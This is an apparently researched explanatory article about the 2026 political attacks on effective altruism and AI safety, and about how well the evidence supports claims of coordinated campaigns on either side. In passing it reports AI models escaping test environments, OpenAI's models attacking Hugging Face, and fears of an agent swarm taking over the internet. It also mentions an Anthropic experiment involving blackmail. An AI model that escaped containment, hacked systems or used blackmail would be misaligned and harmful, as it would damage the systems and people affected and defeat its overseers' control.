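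Nobody outside Innovation Council knows who its donors are. The best clue is a Utah company filing that lists three directors. *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reports that two of them are senior executives of Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm Sacks founded, and that the third appears to be a fundraising consultant close to Vice President JD Vance. Craft said that it is not a donor and has no part in the group, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in their own time. That may be true, and directors aren't necessarily donors. But Sacks has spent a year accusing others of using rich backers to disguise a campaign as public opinion, and readers of the group's material would want to know that two of his colleagues help run the group.

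Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found that the group had published and later taken down pages calling worries about AI safety, lost jobs and data centres' energy use "hoaxes". The group did not explain why it removed them. The claim fails the first question in the test, because people can be wrong about a risk without inventing it, and data centres' energy use appears on their electricity bills. The group has since registered a lobbyist, sponsored a policy event with Breitbart News and become more active on social media, including in September 2026.

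## Why did the Trump administration make effective altruism a target in 2026?

Until early 2026, the attacks on effective altruism in Washington came mostly from journalists, lobbyists and David Sacks, who spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". On 27 February the defense secretary joined them during a contract dispute. In September several officials attacked the movement within a few days of each other, just after the heads of the biggest AI companies had asked for a slowdown.

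### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei refused because he feared the military might use them for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones.

The administration already called such restrictions "woke". In a January speech at SpaceX, Hegseth promised that his department's AI "will not be woke" (Angelo, 2026, *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic*). In the last week of February, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to comply. Amodei replied on Thursday that the company could not "in good conscience accede", according to jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon*.

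On Friday 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth posted a statement on X. *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026) reproduced it the same day. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to strong-arm the military, and he called its principles "defective altruism". He then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred every military contractor from doing business with it. jasmi.news pointed out that even the Chinese companies Tencent and DeepSeek did not have that label.

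Part of Hegseth's complaint was that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Many people who don't object to effective altruism would agree that elected officials should decide how an army fights. But a supplier that refuses to sell for one purpose doesn't have a veto if the customer can buy from another company, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

The claim about effective altruism has much less support. Hegseth offered no evidence that Anthropic's conditions came from the movement, and one of them was an engineering judgement that any manufacturer might make. In *Department of War*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the statement, one commenter reminded Anthropic's admirers that the company objected to autonomous weapons because it thought the technology wasn't reliable enough yet, not because it opposed them in principle.

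Anthropic sued in March, and Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures later that month in a preliminary ruling. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) took the ruling as confirmation that the measures were a punishment. In August, Lin ruled that the measures were illegal. She wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its own model, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

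The government's lawyers had defended the measures on different grounds from Hegseth's. At a hearing in July, they argued that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, an argument similar to one AI safety researchers have made for years.

Lin's ruling is unusually good evidence about intent, but she was judging the penalties, not the remarks about effective altruism. The government was also expected to fight the decision, and a second case about a different Pentagon rule was still before an appeals court in Washington when she ruled.

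### September 2026, day by day

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems. In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, resigned in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that some people in the field thought AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

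Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that colleagues called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" and that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan to keep building AI.

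That week Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested instead that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the coming elections and with the threat that open-source AI posed to the big companies.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on America "should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

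In Ireland on Sunday, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. On Monday 14 September he wrote six posts on Truth Social. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the idea of AI destroying humanity was a wilder hoax than the investigation into his links with Russia. He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, called its members "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).

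Trump gave no source for some of what he wrote that day. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, notes that he claimed the Chinese president had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, without saying where the announcement was made. He also claimed that Google was building in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Google had announced a €13 billion investment there the week before, but Trump cited no statement from the company about permits. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him anyway.

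Later that Monday Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was being interviewed on stage at the *All-In* podcast's conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told thousands of investors and executives that "the robots will not be taking over". Nvidia makes chips that would go unsold if AI development slowed. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) thinks Trump was adding his own grievances to a story his Silicon Valley allies were already telling, that somebody had manufactured the panic.

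The Pentagon brought effective altruism into that story at the start of the same week, when it posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and added that the United States would "continue to be AI DOMINANT!" Scribner reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

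On 17 September, Semafor described these posts as part of a pro-AI meme campaign by the administration. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The Pentagon published its slogan from an official account, which is public evidence that the government was involved.

On 21 September, Trump again dismissed the idea of robots attacking people and promised to speed up, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

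### The memo about Dario Amodei

In the same week, a memo about effective altruism began to circulate inside the White House. Axios obtained a copy, and *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. Agence France-Presse later called it "a White House memo" in the article eNCA carried, but Axios is the better authority because it had the document. The memo is therefore evidence of what an outside ally wanted the president to think, rather than of what the government had decided to say.

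The author wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline", and listed Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. A section of the memo headed "The Anthropic knot" described their ties, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky. The author accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", hypothetical future people over the living and possible machine minds over Americans, and also brought up abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried.

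The ties to effective altruism are real, though Dario Amodei has denied being a member. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she doesn't identify with the term, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write Claude's constitution, said it was "not a theme of the organization". None of them denied the old connections, so both sides could be right.

The line about shrimp and families is misleading because it presents the movement's principle, that distant strangers, animals and future people count too, as a claim that they count for more. Since a donation usually goes further in a poor country, much of effective altruists' money does leave the United States, and an American voter may reasonably dislike that. The claim about machine minds attributes to the whole movement a worry that only some members have.

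The memo did not directly connect most of this to Amodei. Curi and Caputo point out that it never tied him to abortion or veganism, and never linked those issues to Bankman-Fried, whom it also mentions. It left readers to infer the connection, as guilt by association usually does.

This memo comes closest to a smear of anything in the September campaign. Its main charge is misleading, and the past work of Amodei's brother-in-law has no bearing on whether a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. The memo's purpose is also fairly clear. Sources told Axios that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. One source close to the administration called him the embodiment of a "globalist approach to innovation".

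Personal distaste also played a part. Months earlier, when some of Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, White House officials advised against it. One of them told Axios that "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company also disliked the movement, telling Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

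Conservative newspapers and websites used similar language. The *New York Post* had already called the movement "cult-like" in November 2025, and later called it a "wacky cult". The *Daily Caller* called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit supply, so the word fits three rival chief executives who all want to slow down better than it fits people who give 10% of their income to charity. However, Altman was asking for governments to coordinate the slowdown, while cartels normally try to avoid government attention.

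### What critics said about Jacob Coxon

Critics were questioning Coxon's story within two days. On 10 September the conservative site Townhall published Bolt's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), whose headline said the story had become "a lot more complicated".

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence and has little patience with people who want to stop it, made the fullest version of the case. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon was a long-standing believer who had joined the companies to change them, then waited for the right moment to act. He thought the public had mistaken Coxon for a programmer who became frightened by what he was building.

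Most of Goertzel's evidence is about the years before Coxon joined OpenAI. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies philanthropy, he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme run by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures. Goertzel could not confirm the figure and called it "online gossip", though he was sure the programme had existed. He also pointed to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service that has long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and influence them from within.

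If these details are right, they affect how strong Coxon's alarm is as evidence. A researcher who became worried only after seeing the inside of two AI companies would tell outsiders more about those companies than one who was already worried when he arrived. Coxon had also been at Anthropic only briefly (reports range from six weeks to four months), so it was fair to ask how much of the company he had seen.

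But this affects only the claims that people have to take on trust, and other people at Anthropic confirmed the main ones. Amodei agreed with most of what Coxon wrote two months before Anthropic's flotation, when he had a commercial reason to play it down. Coxon also gave up shares by leaving two months before they were due to vest. Goertzel accepted that Coxon was technically excellent and that his fear "seems heartfelt", which is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's use of the word "manipulation".

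On 24 September, Pirate Wires, which had reported on Dan Hendrycks's company two years earlier, made a more specific accusation. It said that a public relations firm called DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews. DEY. represents many prominent people in AI safety, and Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. One anonymous source said the firm had also booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to overlap with Coxon's announcement. The claims appear in a summary that SmokingJoe (2026), a user of the conservative forum Free Republic, reposted as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

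The timing matters most. It would be unremarkable for someone whose posts reached 100 million people overnight to hire a firm the next morning to help handle the calls. If DEY. knew about the resignation beforehand, then it was a planned event, and Coxon's denial was misleading at best. The only evidence that DEY. knew is the claim about Soares, which rests on one unnamed person. Coxon's best-known answer to his critics is a line from the original posts, written before any of them had responded, in which he said that his fears were "not a marketing stunt".

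He should have disclosed any help he had, because the public was treating him as a witness with no organisation behind him and legislators were citing him within a day. But if his account of the AI company was true, a publicist's help would not make it false.

People can raise a similar question about METR, given its origins in Paul Christiano's research organisation and his friendships at Anthropic. Its independence is a fair subject because it sometimes relies on company data that nobody else can see, so outsiders have to take some of its findings on trust. The best evidence on this is METR's statement in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. A captured evaluator would have had good reason to leave that out.

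### The administration's reasons

Trump's main argument was that China was "the only one that is happy" about the campaign against AI and data centres, and that the United States must not throw away its lead. This is a serious objection to any slowdown that only American companies observe. Altman implicitly accepted it when he asked for help with international coordination.

This objection is weaker against the international kind, and Chinese officials sounded more worried about AI than Trump suggested. The day before Trump's posts, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had warned that AI endangered China's security, and singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their hacking abilities.

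The administration also distrusted the companies' motives. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vance had said in Paris in February 2025 that AI companies asking for rules might want to crush their future competitors. Sacks had made the same accusation.

Vance's suspicion has precedent. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that put American tobacco under federal regulation, and its rivals complained that the law would protect Marlboro. But Vance's argument is hard to reconcile with Trump's, because rules that would bankrupt Anthropic would not make it rich. Different rules could have either effect. A light licensing scheme might protect big companies, while a real halt would ruin them, so a critic has to say which proposal he means.

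Another reason was the economic cost of slowing AI. Trump called AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", and a slower build-out would mean fewer orders for chips and construction materials. In *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, published in the *Washington Examiner*, Doescher (2026) complained that Democrats had "marched in lockstep" behind AI executives who wanted Washington to regulate them.

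Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax.

### Why critics think the movement was a convenient target

A president could argue that a slowdown would help China, or give any of these other reasons, without mentioning effective altruism. Nolan and Forlini therefore see the attacks as an attempt to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. They also think the administration feared that any slowdown would bring down the stock market, which AI shares had been propping up.

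They describe effective altruism as a "textbook political target". Some of its mostly left-leaning members have argued for open borders or said that gender is a social construct, which gave hostile social media accounts plenty of material to use against it. A philosophy is also much easier to mock than a list of security incidents, and few voters already had strong feelings about effective altruism.

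The order of events fits that explanation. Officials had known about the movement's links to AI safety for years, and Sacks had been complaining about them since 2025. Hegseth brought them up on the day he punished Anthropic, and the Pentagon did so again within days of Amodei's essay. Both times, the government's immediate problem was that Anthropic had contradicted it, and effective altruism let officials talk about the beliefs of the company's leaders instead of what those leaders were saying about weapons or hacking.

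Some officials may also have believed what they said. Michael, for example, sounds as if he has read about longtermism and disliked it. Trump's movement had also been allied with Silicon Valley investors since before the 2024 election, and officials would probably have heard a lot about "doomers" from them. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, describes that alliance as an unlikely marriage of convenience that has lasted remarkably well. Officials could have been sincere and still found the attacks convenient, but the evidence for convenience is better because some of it comes from Trump's own allies talking to Axios.

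### Policy moved the other way

While officials mocked people who worried about AI, the government was starting to act on some of the same worries. This began in the spring with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways into computer systems that the government considered it a security risk. In May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that officials were discussing a formal review of powerful models before release, an idea close to the Biden order that Trump had revoked. It also reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models. The column's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

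By then, some administration officials were phasing Anthropic's models out of government while others were trying to get one of them, Mythos, into more agencies. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to about 120, saying it was too dangerous. In June, Trump issued an AI oversight order of his own.

Despite the September campaign, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, 15 days after the "hoax" posts and five days after Axios published the memo. The accord is a set of voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, had agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

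On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

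The last remark probably explains the contradiction best. The administration objected to binding rules and to anyone but the president setting limits on AI, not to all oversight. The accord is voluntary and the task force answers to the president, so the administration could hire auditors in December without abandoning its September position, though hiring them is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole thing is a hoax.

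The best-documented attacks on effective altruism by officials date from February and September. By November Trump was talking about guardrails and regulation, and the harshest language came from outside the administration. The *Washington Examiner* published an article on an "AI doomsday death cult" in October, and on 16 November Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to share articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". But the administration had not withdrawn its earlier attacks, and when Agence France-Presse visited an effective altruist conference that autumn, it still described the movement as facing "bitter criticism from the Trump administration".

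## How strong is the evidence that either side is running a coordinated campaign?

The two sides had been accusing each other of buying support for a year by the time the Pentagon was posting slogans about effective altruism. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks and OpenAI's Jason Kwon separately alleged that some AI safety advocates were serving their own interests or those of hidden billionaires. Safety groups make similar accusations against the AI industry.

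Both sides organise. Open letters need people to draft them and collect signatures, and super PACs exist to plan advertising. A campaign becomes dishonest when it hides who is paying or giving instructions, or presents hired speakers as independent. The two best-known investigations, one from each side, mostly found that people were organising and knew each other, and left readers to infer any dishonesty.

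### Tyler Johnston's map of the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) asked whether the hostility that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation was sincere or coordinated. Using AI tools, he searched X by keyword, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack and plotted how often each appeared each day. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

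Versions of these arguments had long existed, but each spiked immediately after the resignation. Many of the accounts pushing them had an obvious stake, including those of Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, the White House and Alliance for the Future, an anti-regulation group that does not name its donors. Johnston concluded that the industry's accusation against safety groups applies equally to the industry.

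The list of accounts is useful because it shows that several of that month's angry threads came from organisations with money or power at stake, but it doesn't show that the accounts acted together. Coxon's posts had 173 million views when Johnston wrote, and polling he cites found that AI's importance to the public had grown more in a week than in the previous year. Anyone who already disliked AI safety had a reason to post about it that week, whether or not somebody asked them to.

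The sudden interest in METR looks more suspicious, because few people would think of attacking a small measurement nonprofit without prompting. Johnston himself offers an innocent explanation, that Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI development probably drew attention to such groups.

The bigger problem is that Johnston found the accounts by searching for the attacks, so he can't use them to work out how much of the backlash came from the industry. For that he would have needed a sample of everyone who criticised AI safety that month. He also had no comparison group, such as the same accounts' reaction to another big story, or the reaction of accounts with no stake in AI. Johnston himself reports that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, and that a few were left-wing critics who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. This suggests that the attacks could spread without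 anyone paying for them.

Johnston is not neutral either. He founded The Midas Project, which OpenAI subpoenaed and which is linked to Model Republic, where the analysis appeared. He says an anonymous account has attacked him with AI-generated posts. A reader of one of his earlier articles complained that Model Republic's own "about" page did not name an author. But Johnston also says that many well-funded groups are trying to get warnings about AI in front of the public, and that they deserve scepticism too.

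### The Stanford Review follows the ties

Five weeks later, *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026) made the opposite case in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper. The article alleges that Silicon Valley's effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-imposed slowdown, and that they exploited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, Coxon's resignation and an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

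On 28 July, a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed the letter. It credited two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, with organisational support. Wang then looked up the people and donors behind both:

- Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. Hedley was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, and advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.
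- Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, used to work at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist. In April Adler gave money to a PAC that gets most of its funds from Public First, which Anthropic supports.
- Encode lists its financial supporters on its website, and Wang connects two of them to the movement.

Hedley's ties go back more than a decade, and it is fair to say that people close to effective altruism helped organise the letter. But the letter named both nonprofits, so their involvement was public.

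Other links are much weaker. Hedley became a director of Longview in 2024, after Bankman-Fried's fund had collapsed in 2022. The Roots of Progress Institute promotes technological progress, so it is an unlikely place to train people who want to slow technology down. Wang describes Anthropic as Public First's main funder, but Anthropic had supplied only a quarter of the money the group reported raising by the end of June. Adler has also passed on other researchers' fears about Anthropic to the press, which an agent of the company would be unlikely to do.

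Wang also points out that two members of Congress who introduced AI bills on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, had received donations connected with Anthropic. One was Ted Lieu, whose bill would require a "kill switch" for dangerous systems. A bill that appears in two days was probably already in preparation, but legislators often keep a draft ready until an event gets their colleagues' attention. Lieu has also been worried about advanced AI since 2023.

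The word "premeditated" is the hardest part to support. Unless OpenAI took part in the plan, nobody could have scheduled its models' escape, and a week is enough time to write a short letter and circulate it at a few companies. A draft dated before the incident, or messages about waiting for one, would be evidence of planning. The article's evidence about Hedley and Adler consists of jobs, donations and forum accounts.

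Peter Thiel, whose venture firm invests in AI, co-founded the *Stanford Review* in 1987. Nothing suggests he had any part in the article. But he was also once the main donor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, so by Wang's method the newspaper is connected to the people it accuses.

### Why finding a tie proves so little

A made-up example shows how easily an investigator can find a link. Suppose that 40% of the organisations in a field get money from the same large funder, and that a new group has five ties to organisations in that field, such as its founder's last job, an adviser's employer and a donor. Suppose also that the ties are independent, so knowing where one leads doesn't help you predict where the others lead.

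Each of the five ties has a 60% chance of leading to something the big funder doesn't fund. The chance that all five do is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. So there is about a 92% chance of finding at least one link to the funder, even if the group has never taken instructions from anyone.

Now suppose that a link is certain to exist if the funder really is running the group. An investigator would then find one 100% of the time if the accusation were true and 92% of the time if it were false. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.09, meaning that a link is about 1.09 times as likely to be found if the accusation is true as if it is false. This is very close to 1, the ratio for useless evidence. Someone who began with a 10% estimate of the chance of coordination should raise it to 10.8%.

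The result depends on how many ties the investigator checks:

| Ties checked | Chance of a link without coordination | Likelihood ratio | A 10% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 21.7% |
| 3 | 78% | 1.28 | 12.4% |
| 5 | 92% | 1.08 | 10.8% |
| 10 | 99% | 1.01 | 10.1% |

Real ties aren't independent, because people hire their friends and funders follow each other's lead. Five ties might be equivalent to only two or three independent ones, which would make a link somewhat more informative than the table suggests. But investigators usually check more than five. Wang's article covers forum accounts, conference talks, old jobs, advisory posts, political donations and institutional funders, and a link through any of them would have supported its story.

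Johnston's analysis has the same weakness. People who post about AI policy every day mostly work in technology, investment or politics, so a list of dozens of them will include some with industry ties. The spikes he reports are no more informative, because critics would have reacted at once to posts that reached more than 100 million people, with or without a plan. The ratio is therefore again close to 1.

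Other evidence can be far more informative. Suppose an investigator would find an undisclosed contract in half of all coordinated campaigns and in only 1% of spontaneous ones. The ratio would then be 50, and finding such a contract would raise the 10% suspicion to about 85%.

### Did Coxon stage his resignation?

Goertzel at first believed Coxon's story, but changed his mind after his son Zar looked into Coxon's past. Only a week after the resignation, Goertzel published what he called a "quickly-assembled" post claiming that Coxon had planned it with help from a practised network.

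The case rests mostly on the fellowship and scholarship that Coxon reportedly held before he joined OpenAI. Goertzel adds that Coxon told *Time* he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of how AI might go wrong. He infers that Coxon's aim was advocacy, but someone who resigned out of sincere alarm would probably want to do the same work. Goertzel has an interest too, since he wants to build the technology Coxon warned about. He writes that he would probably hire Coxon to work on pretraining if Coxon weren't a "doomer".

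Goertzel says Coxon probably timed his resignation for effect, but he gives no evidence, and the timing doesn't help him much. By leaving when he did, Coxon gave up his shares, and he told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If he had waited until November, he could have kept the shares and resigned around the time of Anthropic's flotation, when the financial press was watching. Goertzel could answer that giving up the money made Coxon more believable, or that September was better because the elections were still to come. Both are possible, but if almost any date would have fitted the theory, the date Coxon chose is not evidence for it.

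Pirate Wires published an anonymous claim that a public relations firm knew about the resignation beforehand. A contract or an email from before 8 September would confirm the claim and make it much stronger evidence, but neither has become public.

Some of Coxon's defenders overstate their case too. Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter, argues that no astroturf campaign could get over 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. But a publicist can plan an announcement without being able to guarantee its success. The size of the audience shows that many people cared about what Coxon said, but it doesn't show whether he acted alone.

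### What would count as proof?

Payments for posts, shared drafts, instructions, undisclosed contracts and accounts from insiders would all be hard to explain away.

OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) provides an example of evidence for a coordinated campaign. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that had generated social media posts criticising American data centres. The users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese asking for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. Because they used ChatGPT, OpenAI had both the prompts and the drafts.

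Outsiders can't inspect the logs, and OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits if people who oppose them look foreign. Still, this is much stronger evidence than a shared funder. It supports the claim that somebody in China was trying to join the argument, but not the larger claim that Americans who object to data centres are working for China, since they had their own complaints about electricity and water.

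### Paid posts and fake reporters on the industry's side

In the spring of 2026, an agency offered Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, money to spread a message about the dangers of Chinese AI. She wrote about the offer for *Wired* instead. According to Obsolete, the agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video on behalf of Build American AI, the sister organisation of Leading the Future. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, described its aims to Lorenz. This is direct evidence of payment and instruction, though the message was about China, not AI safety researchers.

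In November, Model Republic traced a set of articles to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing company, and some of them attacked AI safety. Its reporter found the posts promoting the articles through their links. Each link passed through a tracking address with a code for the influencer and the campaign before reaching the article, and many then listed Urban Legend as the source of the visit. Under 2023 terms in the company's software, it pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. One influencer who had shared more than 100 of the links also invited followers to become paid influencers and linked to Urban Legend's site.

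More than 8,000 posts used the tracking address, most of them unrelated to AI. About two dozen campaigns concerned AI, and most of them either attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported the administration's line on selling chips to China. Five of the promoted articles came from one site, Trending Politics, which filed four of them as sponsored content, so somebody probably paid for the articles as well as the posts.

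This is good evidence of a hidden paid operation, but it mostly doesn't show who the customers were. One post was labeled an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the Innovation Council Action adviser who had attacked Humans First. Several campaigns helped Nvidia, but it could have benefited without paying for them. Urban Legend declined to comment.

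An earlier investigation, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), had less evidence. It found suspicious similarities among January posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. The tracking links make it more plausible that such campaigns are for sale, but they don't show that anyone paid for those posts.

#### The reporter who probably didn't exist

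In April, Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from "Michael Chen", a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Tom's Hardware reports that the email contained loaded questions and offered only a written interview. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) found no sign of Chen. An AI detector classed 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely machine-written and another 28% as partly so. The site's public code included a button for generating a story and a field for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask. Whoever ran the site typically took 44 seconds to deal with all of an automated reviewer's objections to an article.

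One article attacked John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks. That remark was fair to criticise, but the site also named the clients of his video business, which had nothing to do with AI, and said it had asked them whether they would keep working with him. This looks like an attempt to cut off his income.

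Johnston's argument about who paid for the site began as a chain of associations much like Wang's. The site's subjects matched the clients of a Republican public relations firm. One of those clients was the consultancy Targeted Victory, whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI, and others favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency and Republican Senate candidates, which would be consistent with a firm working for many clients.

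Leading the Future then confirmed a business connection that Johnston had only inferred. According to Obsolete, it said an outside vendor had apparently used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the relationship. The statement doesn't show that Leading the Future ordered any of the articles, or that OpenAI paid for them, as critics often say. OpenAI denies funding either Leading the Future or Build American AI, although Obsolete reports that Build American AI's director called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist.

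#### "John Doomer"

Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". "John Doomer" posted violent warnings about AI, including a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack on Sam Altman's house. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says that almost all the accounts spreading the network's content belonged to affiliates of Leading the Future, including Josh Vlasto, one of the group's leaders, and Kwon.

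If the connection is right, someone on the industry's own side wrote some of the rhetoric that industry figures blamed on AI safety advocates. That would be worse than an ordinary smear, because it would mean fabricating the evidence for one. But The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, describes the network only as "tied to people connected to" Leading the Future. That description doesn't establish who wrote the posts, whether a client approved them, or whether the writer meant them as a crude joke. The posts were a "false flag" only if the writer intended to make the other side look violent, and the published accounts don't prove that.

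### What AI safety groups pay for

AI safety groups also pay people to post. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley that required participating creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, paid for a YouTube collaboration that got 1.6 million views and sponsored a SciShow episode that got 1.8 million. ControlAI's own channel received about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026.

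If paying for posts makes a campaign coordinated, then this is a coordinated campaign, and safety advocates who say that concern about AI is spreading on its own should mention it. It differs from Urban Legend mainly in its openness. ControlAI's head discussed the sponsorships with a reporter, and anyone can read the institute's application form. Even so, some viewers may not have known who paid for the videos they watched.

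The money also seems to buy attention for a subject more often than agreement. Hank Green, who made the paid SciShow episode, said he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Others exaggerated without being paid to. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, described changing "blackmail" to "murder" in the title of a video about an Anthropic experiment, after which the video reached 10 million views. The word came from a detail in Anthropic's paper, but it made a laboratory test sound like a crime.

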